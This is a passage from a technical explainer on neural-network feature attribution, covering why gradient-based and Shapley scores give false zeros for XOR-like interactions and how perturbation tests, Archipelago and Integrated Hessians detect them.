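Another version of the Shapley value averages the output over all data points that match the input on the features present. For independent, balanced features, this also gives each member of a parity f/k. On real data it can make the opposite error and give nonzero scores to features the model ignores, because those features can carry information about the ones it uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model ignored seven of the ten features. This version still gave those seven nonzero scores, while baseline Shapley values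 gave them zero.

### Gradient × input at a corner

At a corner in ±1 coding, the derivative of parity for feature i is the product of the other features, so gradient × input gives

s_i · ∂f/∂s_i = f(s)

for every feature. The k scores add up to k·f(s), which is k times the output. On the line from the centre, the output grows as t^k, so it is steepest at the end. Gradient × input uses only this final slope, which is k times the average slope that Integrated Gradients uses.

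In a model with several terms, the overcount also distorts comparisons between them. Consider 2·s1 + s2·s3·s4·s5 at the corner where all five features are +1. Gradient × input gives 2 to s1 and 1 to each of the others, so the group of four appears to contribute 4. Integrated Gradients from the centre gives 2 to s1 and ¼ to each of the others, so the group's total is 1, which is its actual contribution.

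Gradient × input has an advantage for finding relevant features on this polynomial. The polynomial is linear in each feature, so a feature's score is exactly the output minus what the output would be with that feature set to zero. In 0/1 coding, if m features are on, each of them scores +1 when m is odd and −1 when m is even. The XOR input (1, 1) gets (−1, −1), whereas Integrated Gradients from the all-off corner gives (0, 0). Features that are off still score 0 because their derivative is multiplied by 0.

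This advantage disappears if the network is flat at the corners. For tanh(5·s1·s2), gradient × input is about ±0.0009 per feature, while Integrated Gradients from the centre gives almost exactly ±½. For the cosine network, gradient × input is 0 at every corner.

### The symmetric code

In the symmetric code, the activation is h = μ + s·v and the output is s². Integrated Gradients starts from the inactive state μ and follows s from 0 to +1 or −1. The derivative of the output with respect to h_i is 2·s·v_i, so coordinate i scores v_i² in both cases. For v = (0.6, 0.8), the scores are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to the full effect of 1.

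If the baseline is the opposite active state, s goes from −1 to +1. The output falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, so the derivative has opposite signs on the two halves of the path. The halves cancel, and every coordinate scores 0. Comparing any two active examples with opposite signs gives the same result.

The zero vector is a poor baseline for activations with a nonzero mean. With μ = (1, 2), the output at zero is 4.84, although no input produces that activation. The scores for the active state (1.6, 2.8) are then about −1.15 and −2.69. They add up to −3.84, even though the feature raises the output from 0 to 1. The total for the inactive state is −4.84. We recover the true effect of 1 only by subtracting the inactive total from the active total.

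The mean activation over the data is an estimate of μ. It is exact if +v and −v are equally common, and a small imbalance changes the scores only slightly. If s is +1 in 30 per cent of the inputs, −1 in 10 per cent and 0 in the rest, the mean is μ + 0.2·v, and the total score of an active state is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 instead of 1. Multiplying the gradient at an active state by the state's displacement from μ gives 2 instead of 1, the same overcount as for a parity of two features.

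### Squaring derivatives before averaging

When a feature's derivatives cancel in an average, squaring them before averaging prevents the cancellation. The derivative of s1·s2 with respect to s1 is s2, which has a mean of 0 over the four corners and a mean square of 1. The mean squared gradient is therefore 1 for both features and 0 for an unused feature. Computing it takes the same backward passes as the ordinary mean, and in this example both features still score 1 if the corners are not equally common.

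For a function with outputs ±1 in this polynomial form, the mean squared derivative with respect to a feature, taken over all corners, equals the feature's influence, which is the fraction of corners where flipping the feature changes the output. Each feature has influence 1 in a parity and ½ in a majority vote of three.

The mean squared derivative minus the square of the mean derivative is the variance of the derivative, which is 0 for a feature that enters only through a linear term. For a majority voter, it is ½ − (½)² = ¼, and for s1·s2 it is 1. A positive variance shows that the feature's effect varies with the input, but doesn't identify which features it depends on. For example, s1·s2 + s3·s4 and s1·s3 + s2·s4 both have a mean squared derivative of 1 for all four features, although they pair the features differently.

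Averaging the product of the derivatives with respect to two different features doesn't identify the partner either. For s1·s2, the derivatives are s2 and s1, and their product averages to 0. Identifying the partner requires a measurement that involves both features together, such as a mixed second derivative or an interaction index.

Squaring gradients before averaging them doesn't help when the individual gradients are already close to zero. For tanh(5·s1·s2), the mean squared derivative at the corners is less than one millionth. Squares also can't cancel, so small random derivatives in a trained network add up to a positive score even for a feature with no real effect on the output. The threshold should therefore be based on the scores of control features that are unrelated to the output.

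### XOR in synthetic images

These calculations assume exact formulas, while benchmarks with known rules also test the methods on trained networks.

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) includes an XOR task with 64 by 64 pixel images. Each image contains a T-shaped and an L-shaped pattern at fixed positions over a noisy background. In one class, both shapes are brighter than the background or both are darker, while in the other class one is brighter and one is darker. The four combinations are equally frequent, so the brightness of one shape alone carries no information about the class.

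A fully connected network and a convolutional network, trained on data sets of 40,000 images, both reached a test accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent on XOR. Sixteen attribution methods were then applied to correctly classified images, with a zero baseline where a method needed one, to measure how much of the attribution fell on the two shapes.

No method was best across all the benchmark's tasks. On XOR, the best performers were PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which use statistics of the training data to estimate which patterns carry the signal. Clark and colleagues expected this, because both shapes are present at fixed positions in every XOR image. When the background noise was smooth, a Laplace filter, which finds edges in an image and doesn't use the network, outperformed nearly all the attribution methods.

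The filter's success reflects what the benchmark measures. Clark and colleagues wanted to count false positives, especially attributions to background pixels that only help the network subtract noise. They chose measures that put little weight on missed features, because a network might rely on only some of the informative pixels. One measure is the share of all attribution that lies on the shapes. A method that put all its attribution on the T and none on the L would get a perfect score on this measure, even if the network used both.

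The benchmark also uses a favourable baseline, an all-zero image. The shapes are added to or subtracted from the background, so this image lies midway between the bright and dark versions, like the centre in ±1 coding. If the output were exactly the product of the two signs, Integrated Gradients would attribute half of it to each shape. The poor scores on XOR therefore reflect attribution to the background more than false zeros.

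*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reuses the XOR images at their original size and adds an 8 by 8 pixel version with 10,000 images. It also keeps the earlier emphasis on false positives.

### Logical rules in small networks

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) directly counted missed features on 21 data sets they built from AND, OR and XOR gates, whose outputs feed into a further gate that determines the class. Most of the data sets use inputs of −1 and +1, and the rest use four values. Their XOR is true when exactly one input is on. This matches the usual XOR for two inputs, but when three inputs are on, parity is true and their XOR is false.

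Each data set also contains inputs that have no effect on the class. A method fails on an example if any input needed to determine the class scores no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input. This criterion is strict because a single noisy score on an irrelevant input can cause a failure. However, Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three ways of treating negative scores and used the best one for each method.

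The study trained convolutional networks and transformers and compared 14 attribution methods on them. The main results come from the roughly 75 per cent of original networks that classified every example correctly. Failure rates were averaged over all data sets, with both classes weighted equally. Integrated Gradients had the lowest rate, 26 per cent. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had a rate of 45 per cent, and the worst method had a rate of 53 per cent.

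All the methods performed worse when XOR gates were involved. On the data sets with only XOR gates, Schwenke and Atzmueller ranked the methods on several criteria and averaged the ranks. Feature permutation, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the change in the output, came first with an average rank of 3.5. Integrated Gradients followed with 4.75, and KernelSHAP had 8.75.

On an exact two-feature XOR with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values would agree, so XOR itself can't explain the gap between them. The comparison used absolute values for Integrated Gradients but replaced negative KernelSHAP scores with zero. Trained networks also respond slightly to irrelevant inputs, which Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect is a major source of error for methods that use only the output.

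They also masked every input that scored no higher than the irrelevant ones and trained new networks on the remaining inputs. These networks were often more accurate than was logically possible from the remaining inputs alone. The average excess was 22 percentage points for Integrated Gradients and 54 for GradCAM++, a method based on the activations of convolutional layers. The new networks could use the positions of the masks to predict part of the answer. High accuracy after removing low-scoring features is therefore weak evidence that those features were unimportant.

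Four of the methods can also score pairs of inputs. To test whether pair scores help, Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged them for each pair of input values in each class and used the resulting table to predict the network's answers. For the transformers' attention weights, the pair table was right in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 60 per cent for a table of single inputs. For SHAP-IQ, which estimates Shapley interactions, the figures were 61 and 53 per cent.

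The researchers also built pair tables from single-feature scores by copying each score across a row. For Integrated Gradients, this raised the rate from 50 to 63 per cent. The copied scores contain no new information about pairs, so part of the improvement must come from recording which input values occur together. XOR gates remained difficult to explain even with pair tables, and Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that a simple explanation of an XOR with n inputs needs scores for groups of n.

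They nevertheless doubt that XOR matters much in practice. They argue that an object in an image is a combination of parts, each of which can take many forms, and that this resembles AND and OR. One object also rarely rules out another, so a dog in a picture doesn't mean there is no cat. They expect text to be similar, and suggest that this is why attribution methods often seem to work reasonably well.

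Negation is a common example of XOR in language. The word "not" can turn a negative judgement into a positive one, or the reverse. If we code the judgement as ±1, and "not" as −1 when present and +1 when absent, the sentiment is their product, which is XOR up to sign. In DistilBERT, a small transformer, Janizek and colleagues found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in the sentence "this movie was not bad".

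Interactions among many features also occur in trained networks. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a method that assumes no interactions among five or more features. It worked well on most tree-based models, but on DistilBERT and an image transformer its errors were about 35 and 41 times as large as those of their own estimator. A direct estimate of interaction strength confirmed that such large groups matter in these networks. These interactions don't prove that a network computes parity, since an AND of five features also contains one. Pure XOR may well be rare, as Schwenke and Atzmueller believe, but the cancellation affects every even interaction term, including those in functions that don't resemble XOR overall.

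## Checking a zero by changing the input

We can check a zero score by making a full-sized change to the feature instead of a tiny one. We run the network before and after the change and compare the outputs, which takes two runs for one feature. Calculations below without a named source follow directly from the formulas.

### Flipping one feature at a time

At any corner, flipping a single feature changes the output of a pure parity if and only if that feature is relevant. With d features, d + 1 runs are therefore enough to find every relevant one: one run on the original input and one with each feature flipped on its own.

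Suppose there are six features, each coded as 0 or 1, and the output is the parity of x2, x3 and x5. At the input (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0), two of these three are on, so the output is 0.

| Flipped feature | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x2 | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| x3 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| x4 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| x5 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 |
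| x6 | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |

Seven runs identify x2, x3 and x5. Integrated Gradients from the all-off baseline scores all six features zero here, because an even number of relevant features is on. Flipping features works equally well if the network computes parity with a cosine or a saturated tanh, because the result doesn't depend on the slope at the corners.

The replacement value must differ from the feature's current value. Occlusion with an all-off baseline sets each feature to 0, but x3 is already 0, so it finds x2 and x5 and misses x3.

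### The second difference

Single flips don't show which features work together. At (0, 0), turning on either feature raises the output from 0 to 1 both for XOR and for the sum x1 + x2. The two functions differ only when both features are on, where XOR is 0 and the sum is 2. The second difference, which is the pair interaction that Deng, Ren and colleagues measured in trained networks, uses all four corners:

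D = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

For XOR, D = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. For the sum, D = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and every other additive function of two features also gives 0. AND gives +1 and OR gives −1.

For small steps, D divided by the product of the two step sizes approximates the mixed second derivative. For large steps in a smooth function, this quotient equals the average of that derivative over the rectangle between the four corners. D can therefore detect an interaction even when the function is flat at one corner.

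With more than two features, D for a pair can depend on the context, meaning the fixed values of the other features. In the parity of three features, D for the first two is −2 when the third is off and +2 when it is on. These values average to 0, although the pair interacts in both contexts. Squaring D before averaging avoids this cancellation, as it does with derivatives.

D also depends on the scale of the output. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) points out that xy contains an interaction but log(xy) doesn't, because it equals log(x) + log(y). Similarly, if two features in a classifier each add 2 to a log-odds score that starts at 0, D is 0 for the score but −0.28 for the corresponding probabilities, which are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98.

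### When a single change has no effect

Each of these functions depends on the feature in question, but at the given input a single change leaves the output as it was.

| Function and input | Change with no effect | Change that works |
|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 at (1, 0) | turn x1 off: 0 → 0 | turn x2 on first, then turn x1 off: 1 → 0 |
| x1·x2 at (0, 0) | turn on either feature: 0 → 0 | turn on both: 0 → 1 |
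| OR at (1, 1) | turn off either feature: 1 → 1 | turn off both: 1 → 0 |
| s² at s = +1 | change s to −1: 1 → 1 | change s to 0: 1 → 0 |

*Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, by MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, works out the general case for the product x·y. If we replace x with random values from the data, the output changes on average by y times the difference between x and its mean. When y is 0, the output is 0 for every x, so replacing x shows no effect unless y also changes.

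In OR, the features are redundant because either one is enough to make the output 1. MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word hardly affects the result, but replacing all of them changes it.

Redundancy also appears in published feature tests. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) studies a model that ranks candidate answers. On a set of mathematics problems, removing either of two features made almost no difference, but removing both caused a drop of 5.7 per cent. Redundancy explains this better than the paper's interpretation that the model relies on the combination of the two, since a ranker that needed both features would already do worse after losing one. *ModelLens* (2026) found a similar overlap between a model's name and its description, which each contributed much less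 when the other was present. Averaging each feature's contribution over many subsets revealed this overlap, which was obscured when features were removed one at a time from the full set.

For the symmetric code, the right replacement value depends on whether the feature is active at the input. If it is active, the replacement must make it inactive, so the mean activation μ works and the opposite active state μ − v doesn't. If it is inactive, replacing it with μ changes nothing, so we must use μ + v or μ − v. Values drawn at random from other inputs cover both cases. If the feature is active in 40 per cent of the data, a draw turns an active feature off 60 per cent of the time.

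Changing several features together can't replace single changes, because flipping both features of an XOR leaves the output unchanged. MacLeod and colleagues suggest changing a set of features together and checking whether the effect equals the sum of the effects of the single changes. For XOR at (1, 1), the joint change has an effect of 0 and the effects of the single changes add up to 2, so there must be an interaction. The comparison takes one more run than the single changes alone, but it doesn't show which members of a larger set interact.

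Features can interact even when their separate effects add up to their joint effect, because interactions can cancel. For example, when all four features in x1·x2 − x3·x4 are on, turning off one at a time changes the output by −1, −1, +1 and +1, which add up to 0. Turning off all four together also changes it by 0, although x1 interacts with x2 and x3 with x4.

### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) turned the second difference into a method called Archipelago, which detects interactions and then scores them. It needs only the network's outputs, an input to explain and a baseline. For each pair of features, it computes D by switching the two features between their input and baseline values, divides D by the step sizes and squares the result.

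A thorough check would average this over every context, meaning every way of setting the remaining features to their input or baseline values. With 40 features, a single pair has 2^38 contexts, about 275 billion. Archipelago uses only two contexts, one with all the remaining features at their input values and one with them all at their baseline values. Because pairs share most of their runs, checking all pairs of p features takes about p² + p + 2 runs, or 1,642 for 40 features.

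These two contexts cover common kinds of interaction. If a classifier recognises a cat only when ear, nose and fur are all present, ear and nose interact when the fur is present, as in the input. The baseline context shows the pair's effect in isolation. For a parity, either context is enough, because every pair of relevant features interacts in all contexts.

Tsang and colleagues assume that no interaction among more than three features requires a mixture of input and baseline values. They find this plausible for text, where the baseline replaces words with a meaningless underscore. The assumption can fail when a feature's absence is informative. For example, suppose a rule is true when x1, x2 and x3 are on and x4, x5 and x6 are off. With an all-on input and an all-off baseline, D is 0 for every pair in both contexts, so Archipelago detects no interactions.

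After finding interacting pairs, the method merges overlapping pairs into larger sets. This captures larger interactions, because features that interact as a group also interact in pairs. But merging can also produce a set with no interaction among all its features. For example, in x1·x2 + x2·x3, the merged set contains all three features, but no term involves all three.

The score of a set is the change in output when its features take their input values and everything else stays at the baseline. Tsang and colleagues keep this score separate from D because the two can have opposite signs. In a negative review, for example, "bad" and "awful" are partly redundant, so D is positive although the words together lower the sentiment. But the score again gives a false zero for XOR. At (1, 1) with an all-off baseline, D is −2, while the score of the pair is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0. We therefore need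 the detection result, not the score, to find out whether the network uses the features.

The detection tests used four artificial functions of 40 features with known interactions. Archipelago ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair on all four. Five competing methods did well on one of the functions, a sum of products. On the other three, four of these methods were close to chance and the fifth, Integrated Hessians, didn't apply.

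Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these functions to suit their contexts. One function contains rules that require 20 features to match the input. Two features in such a rule interact only when the other 18 match, which happens in one of 2^18 (about 262,000) contexts. Randomly sampled contexts therefore almost never reveal the interaction, but the input context does. The tests show that a well-chosen context can reveal such interactions, but not how often trained networks contain them.

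The researchers tested the language model BERT and an image classifier by adding contexts one at a time and checking how much the list of strongest pairs changed. The input and baseline contexts gave rather different lists, and the list quickly became stable after they added a third, random context. This supports using both the input and the baseline, but is weaker evidence that two contexts are enough, because each new context has less weight in the average and so changes the list less anyway.

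They also compared the scores with human labels. For phrases in film reviews, the correlation was 0.84, against 0.79 for the next best method. For image regions, agreement with the labelled objects was 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, against 0.79 for Integrated Gradients. These figures cover only the highest and lowest tenth of the scores. They also measure whether explanations match people's judgement, which may differ from how the network makes its predictions.

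### What others built on it

The 2021 survey *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* describes Archipelago as faster than the earlier interaction methods it reviews. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) uses the average over two contexts to choose which interactions to include in a new, more transparent model. The 2023 fairness study does much the same and notes that using many contexts would be more thorough but require more computation.

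In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) keep Archipelago's definition of an interaction but find interacting pairs with the Hessian instead of by replacing features. They tested both methods by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates and measuring the loss of accuracy. On photographs of birds, H-Sets scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on four networks, while Archipelago scored between 0.06 and 0.55 and was below even Integrated Gradients on all four. But H-Sets works with single pixels and Archipelago with whole image regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Hessian.

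Other methods sample many contexts. *SPEX* (2025) masks features in chosen patterns that let it calculate the strongest interactions without trying every group. It expresses these interactions as parities of the masks. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs. It masks random sets of words, fits decision trees to the network's outputs and extracts the parities from the trees. For a review of 256 words, its largest setting takes 16,384 runs, compared with 65,794 for all pairs in Archipelago's two contexts.

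The saving depends on strong interactions being accompanied by strong interactions among subsets of the same features, which was usually true of the sentiment and image-captioning models tested. A pure parity has no interactions among smaller subsets of its features, and the trees performed poorly in simulations with ten parities of five features each. Flipping one feature at a time would find most or all of those features, because each flip reverses the sign of every parity that contains the flipped feature.

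### Inputs the network never met

The main objection to all these checks is that replacing a feature can create an input unlike anything in the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men, and the model's outputs for those records depend on how it extrapolates.

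In their simulations, they generated 2,000 data points from a linear rule with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, and shuffled one feature at a time. For random forests and neural networks, this method ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true weight, and often above one with a larger weight. The ranking was correct when the features were independent.

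Whether this is an error depends on whether the question is about the model's function or its behavior on real inputs. In another simulation, the target depended only on x1, but a forest trained on correlated x1 and x2 also responded to x2 in regions without data. Shuffling x2 correctly shows that the forest's function depends on x2, but greatly overstates how much x2 matters for real inputs.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose replacement values that fit the other features. They convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the rest, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert back. If the dependence between features follows a certain model, the new points have the same distribution as the data.

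This remedy can also produce false zeros. Suppose x2 is always an exact copy of x1 and the network uses only x1. The prediction errors are then all zero, so the replacement leaves x1 unchanged and x1 appears unused. Borgonovo and colleagues state that such a measure concerns the information a feature adds to the others. Hooker and Mentch also recommend retraining without the feature. This avoids strange inputs but tests a different network, which may use x2 and do just as well.

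For images and sound, no replacement is neutral. In *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) replaced whole recordings before passing them to three sound classifiers. Two labelled an all-zero input as silence, and the third labelled it as music. Random noise usually led to labels such as "white noise" or "static".

The researchers also masked parts of each recording and tracked the scores of all 527 classes. Between 41 and 77 per cent of the movement in these scores was at right angles to the line from the fully masked result to the original one. They attribute this to the replacement and say that methods following a single class can't detect it. However, an additive network can produce the same sideways movement even with a perfectly neutral replacement. If one feature adds 1 to one class and another adds 1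 to a second class, restoring only the first gives a figure of 71 per cent. The labels for fully masked recordings are therefore clearer evidence of the problem.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier labels as healthy after parts without the tumour are blacked out, although the tumour remains visible. They correct this bias with a linear adjustment of the class scores, trained to make predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. The adjustment improved the explanations of two common methods on brain scans. When it is used to check a zero, however, the adjusted outputs are no longer those of the original network, and the training also treats genuine effects of removal as errors.

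Sridhar and colleagues find that the bias depends strongly on the share of features removed. This is a reason to prefer single flips and Archipelago's input context, which replaces at most two features. The baseline context replaces almost all of them, so an interaction that appears only there is more suspect.

### A procedure for checking a zero

1. Choose replacement values that occur in the data. For a yes-or-no feature, use the opposite value. For other features and for activations, use several values from other inputs as well as the mean, and leave out combinations that are impossible.
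2. Change the feature alone at the input where its score was zero. Apply the same kind of change to control features that are known to be irrelevant. If the output changes clearly more than it does for the controls, and does so with more than one replacement value where several exist, the network uses the feature at this input.
3. If nothing happens, repeat the change at other real inputs, where the partner may be present or a redundant feature absent. With 100 randomly chosen inputs and no effect, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the feature matters on its own in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.
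4. Then change the feature together with likely partners, and compute D in both the input and the baseline context. A D clearly above the control level in size, in either context, is evidence that the network uses the pair jointly. Check it with another replacement value if it appears only in the baseline context.
5. If every result is still zero, report which values, inputs and pairs the check covered. The feature may still matter in a rare context or in an interaction of three or more features, which requires differences over larger groups.

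## Using the Hessian at a point and along a path

Computing the second difference requires extra runs of the network for every pair of features. The Hessian contains the corresponding second derivatives for all pairs at one input, and its diagonal also covers features whose effect depends only on their size. Calculations without a named source follow directly from the formulas.

### The Hessian at one point

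The table gives the gradient and the Hessian for the test functions, mostly at points where the gradient is zero or nearly zero.

| Function | Point | Gradient | Diagonal entries | Mixed entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 1 |
| s1·s2 | centre | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 (XOR) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | −2 |
| symmetric code, v = (0.6, 0.8) | μ | (0, 0) | 0.72, 1.28 | 0.96 |
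| symmetric code, v = (1, 0) | μ | (0, 0) | 2, 0 | 0 |
| tanh(5·s1·s2) | centre | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 5 |
| tanh(5·s1·s2) | (1, 1) | (0.0009, 0.0009) | −0.009, −0.009 | −0.008 |
| cos(π·(x1 + x2)) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | −9.87, −9.87 | −9.87 |

For s1·s2, the Hessian's mixed entry is 1 everywhere, so a single Hessian at any input recovers the pair. This works even when one feature's partner is absent, as for x1·x2 at (1, 0). Averaging over inputs leaves the mixed entry at 1 because it is constant. An unused third feature would add a row and a column of zeros.

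The symmetric code f(h) = (v·(h − μ))² has the Hessian 2·v·vᵀ, the matrix whose entry for coordinates i and j is 2·v_i·v_j. Multiplying this matrix by v gives 2·v, so v is an eigenvector (a direction the matrix only stretches) with eigenvalue 2 (the stretching factor). Multiplying it by any vector at right angles to v gives zero, so all other eigenvalues are 0. The top eigenvector is therefore the feature's direction, up to sign, and we can find it without knowing that direction beforehand. The second-order Taylor term for a step of +v or −v is ½·2 = 1, which is exactly the feature's effect.

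The choice of coordinates determines which entries of the Hessian contain this information. If v = (0.6, 0.8), part of it is in the mixed entry. If v lies along one coordinate, all of it is on the diagonal, so a method that reports only mixed entries misses it. Since a network's activations can encode a feature in any direction, someone looking for a symmetric code should compute eigenvectors of the whole Hessian.

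The Hessian's eigenvectors do not always match the individual features. If an output is the sum of two symmetric codes with perpendicular directions and equal weights, both eigenvalues are 2. Any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane then fits equally well, so the Hessian identifies the plane but not the two features. For s1·s2, the eigenvectors are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which mix the two features, because s1·s2 = ¼·(s1 + s2)² − ¼·(s1 − s2)². When the features are the coordinates, as they are here, the Hessian's individual entries are easier to interpret than its eigenvectors.

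### Saturation shrinks the entries and can reverse them

The mixed derivative of tanh(5·s1·s2), with p = s1·s2, is

5·(1 − tanh²(5p))·(1 − 10p·tanh(5p))

The mixed derivative equals 5 at the centre and about −0.008 at every corner. The negative sign is correct at (1, 1), where the slope in s1 rises from 0.0009 to 0.07 as s2 falls from 1 to 0.5. Over the whole square, though, the interaction is positive. The second difference is 4.0, and dividing it by the product of the two steps, 2·2, gives an average mixed derivative of 1.0. The mixed derivative is positive only where s1·s2 lies between about −0.15 and +0.15, and no input in the data lies in that range.

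A large entry can also have a misleading sign. In the cosine version of XOR, the mixed entry at (1, 1) is −9.87, but the second difference is +4. A clearly nonzero Hessian at a point is good evidence that the output depends on the features near that point, while a zero Hessian is weaker evidence that it doesn't. The Hessian's size and sign describe the surface near the point and may be a poor guide to the effect of turning a feature on or off.

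Janizek and colleagues found this problem in a trained network that computes XOR. The network is so flat at all four inputs that every Hessian entry is zero there. They use the example to criticize an earlier method that averages input Hessians over the data, because that average is also zero for this network.

### Applying Integrated Gradients to itself

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by following a path from a baseline, and Integrated Hessians does the same for second derivatives. Janizek and colleagues note that the score φ_i is itself a function of the input x, so Integrated Gradients can explain it too if the network is smooth enough. The result, Γ_ij, is the part of feature i's score that the method attributes to feature j.

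For two different features, the derivation has two steps. The first differentiates φ_i with respect to x_j:

∂φ_i/∂x_j = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + α·(x − x')) dα

The factor α comes from the chain rule, because the point on the path moves only α times as far as x does. The second step evaluates this derivative at x' + β·(x − x'), averages it over β from 0 to 1, and multiplies by x_j − x'_j. At that point feature i has covered only the fraction β of its displacement, which contributes a factor β:

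Γ_ij = (x_i − x'_i)·(x_j − x'_j) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x' + αβ·(x − x')) dα dβ

The self term Γ_ii has the same form with ∂²f/∂x_i² and (x_i − x'_i)², plus a first-order part:

(x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + αβ·(x − x')) dα dβ

This part arises because φ_i contains the factor x_i − x'_i, which also changes when x_i does.

Only the product u = αβ determines where the Hessian is evaluated, so the double integral reduces to a single integral over u with weight −u·ln(u). The weight is zero at both the baseline and the input and peaks at u ≈ 0.37. A flat region around the input therefore has little effect as long as the function curves earlier on the path.

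Each row of the table Γ adds up to the Integrated Gradients score of that row's feature, and all entries together add up to f(x) − f(x'). In practice a finite sum replaces the integrals, and comparing the total with f(x) − f(x') shows whether the sum has enough points. Janizek and colleagues find that about 50 points are often enough and 300 nearly always are.

For XOR at (1, 1) from the baseline (0, 0), the mixed derivative is −2 everywhere and the average of αβ is ¼, so each mixed term is −2·¼ = −½. The second derivative in a single feature is 0, which leaves only the first-order part of the self term. On the path, ∂f/∂x1 is 1 − 2αβ, with an average of 1 − ½ = ½. The four entries are

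| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | +½ | −½ |
| x2 | −½ | +½ |

Each row sums to 0, the Integrated Gradients score that (1, 1) shares with (0, 0). The individual entries distinguish the two inputs, because all four are 0 at (0, 0), where the input has not moved from the baseline. In the trained XOR network of Janizek and colleagues, the self terms are +5.48 and the mixed terms are −5.48, the same pattern on a larger output scale.

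### What the path leaves out

Applied to the other test functions, the formulas give the following values.

| Function | Baseline and input | Self terms | Each mixed term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR polynomial | (0, 0) to (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR as ½ − ½·cos(π·(x1 + x2)) | (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| s1·s2 | centre to (1, 1) | ¼, ¼ | ¼ | 1 |
| tanh(5·s1·s2) | centre to (1, 1) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
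| symmetric code, v = (0.6, 0.8) | μ to μ + v | 0.24, 0.52 | 0.12 | 1 |
| symmetric code, v = (0.6, 0.8) | μ − v to μ + v | −0.46, −0.46 | 0.46 | 0 |
| symmetric code, v = (1, 0) | μ − v to μ + v | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The path Hessian has almost the same entries for the saturated tanh as for the plain product, so it avoids the point Hessian's failure at the corners. It also detects the symmetric code with v = (0.6, 0.8) between its two active states, where Integrated Gradients gave both coordinates a score of zero.

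The last row shows a false zero. When v lies along one coordinate, only that coordinate changes between the two active states, so its self term must equal the whole change in output, which is 0. But the point Hessian has a diagonal entry of 2 at every point of that path. In the first row, feature x2 still has its baseline value at (1, 0), so every Integrated Hessians entry that involves it is also 0, although turning it on would change the output and the point Hessian has a mixed entry of −2. The point Hessian, including its diagonal, is therefore still worth checking after computing Integrated Hessians.

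The two XOR networks in the tables agree at all four corners, and Integrated Gradients gives them the same scores at (1, 1), but Integrated Hessians gives them different scores. Symmetry and completeness force the two self terms to be equal and the total to be 0, but the size of the mixed term is determined by the network's output between the corners. The size of an interaction score therefore depends partly on how the network interpolates.

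Averaging over several baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them. Janizek and colleagues call this method Expected Hessians and draw the baselines from the training data. For s1·s2 at (1, 1), with all four corners equally likely as baselines, it gives ¼ in every entry, the same result as a single baseline at the centre. In a test with pairwise products, averaging over many baselines identified the important interactions better than either of two single baselines. Baselines from the training data worked better than values drawn at random from each feature's range.

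### The self terms contain part of the interaction

Janizek and colleagues interpret the self term as a feature's main effect, meaning its score minus its interactions with all other features. This is right for an additive model, where Butler and colleagues show that all mixed terms are 0 and each self term equals the change in that feature's own function.

The interpretation fails for the product s1·s2 with the centre as baseline. Moving either feature alone from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, so neither has a separate effect. Yet each self term is ¼, and together they make up half of the total.

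Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the general rule for monomials when the baseline is zero. If feature i has exponent m_i and all the exponents sum to M, Integrated Hessians assigns m_i²/M² of the monomial's value to feature i alone and 2·m_i·m_j/M² to the pair i and j, counting both mixed entries. For s1·s2, the fractions are ¼ for each feature alone and ½ for the pair. For x1²·x2, they are 4/9 for x1, 1/9 for x2 and 4/9 for the pair.

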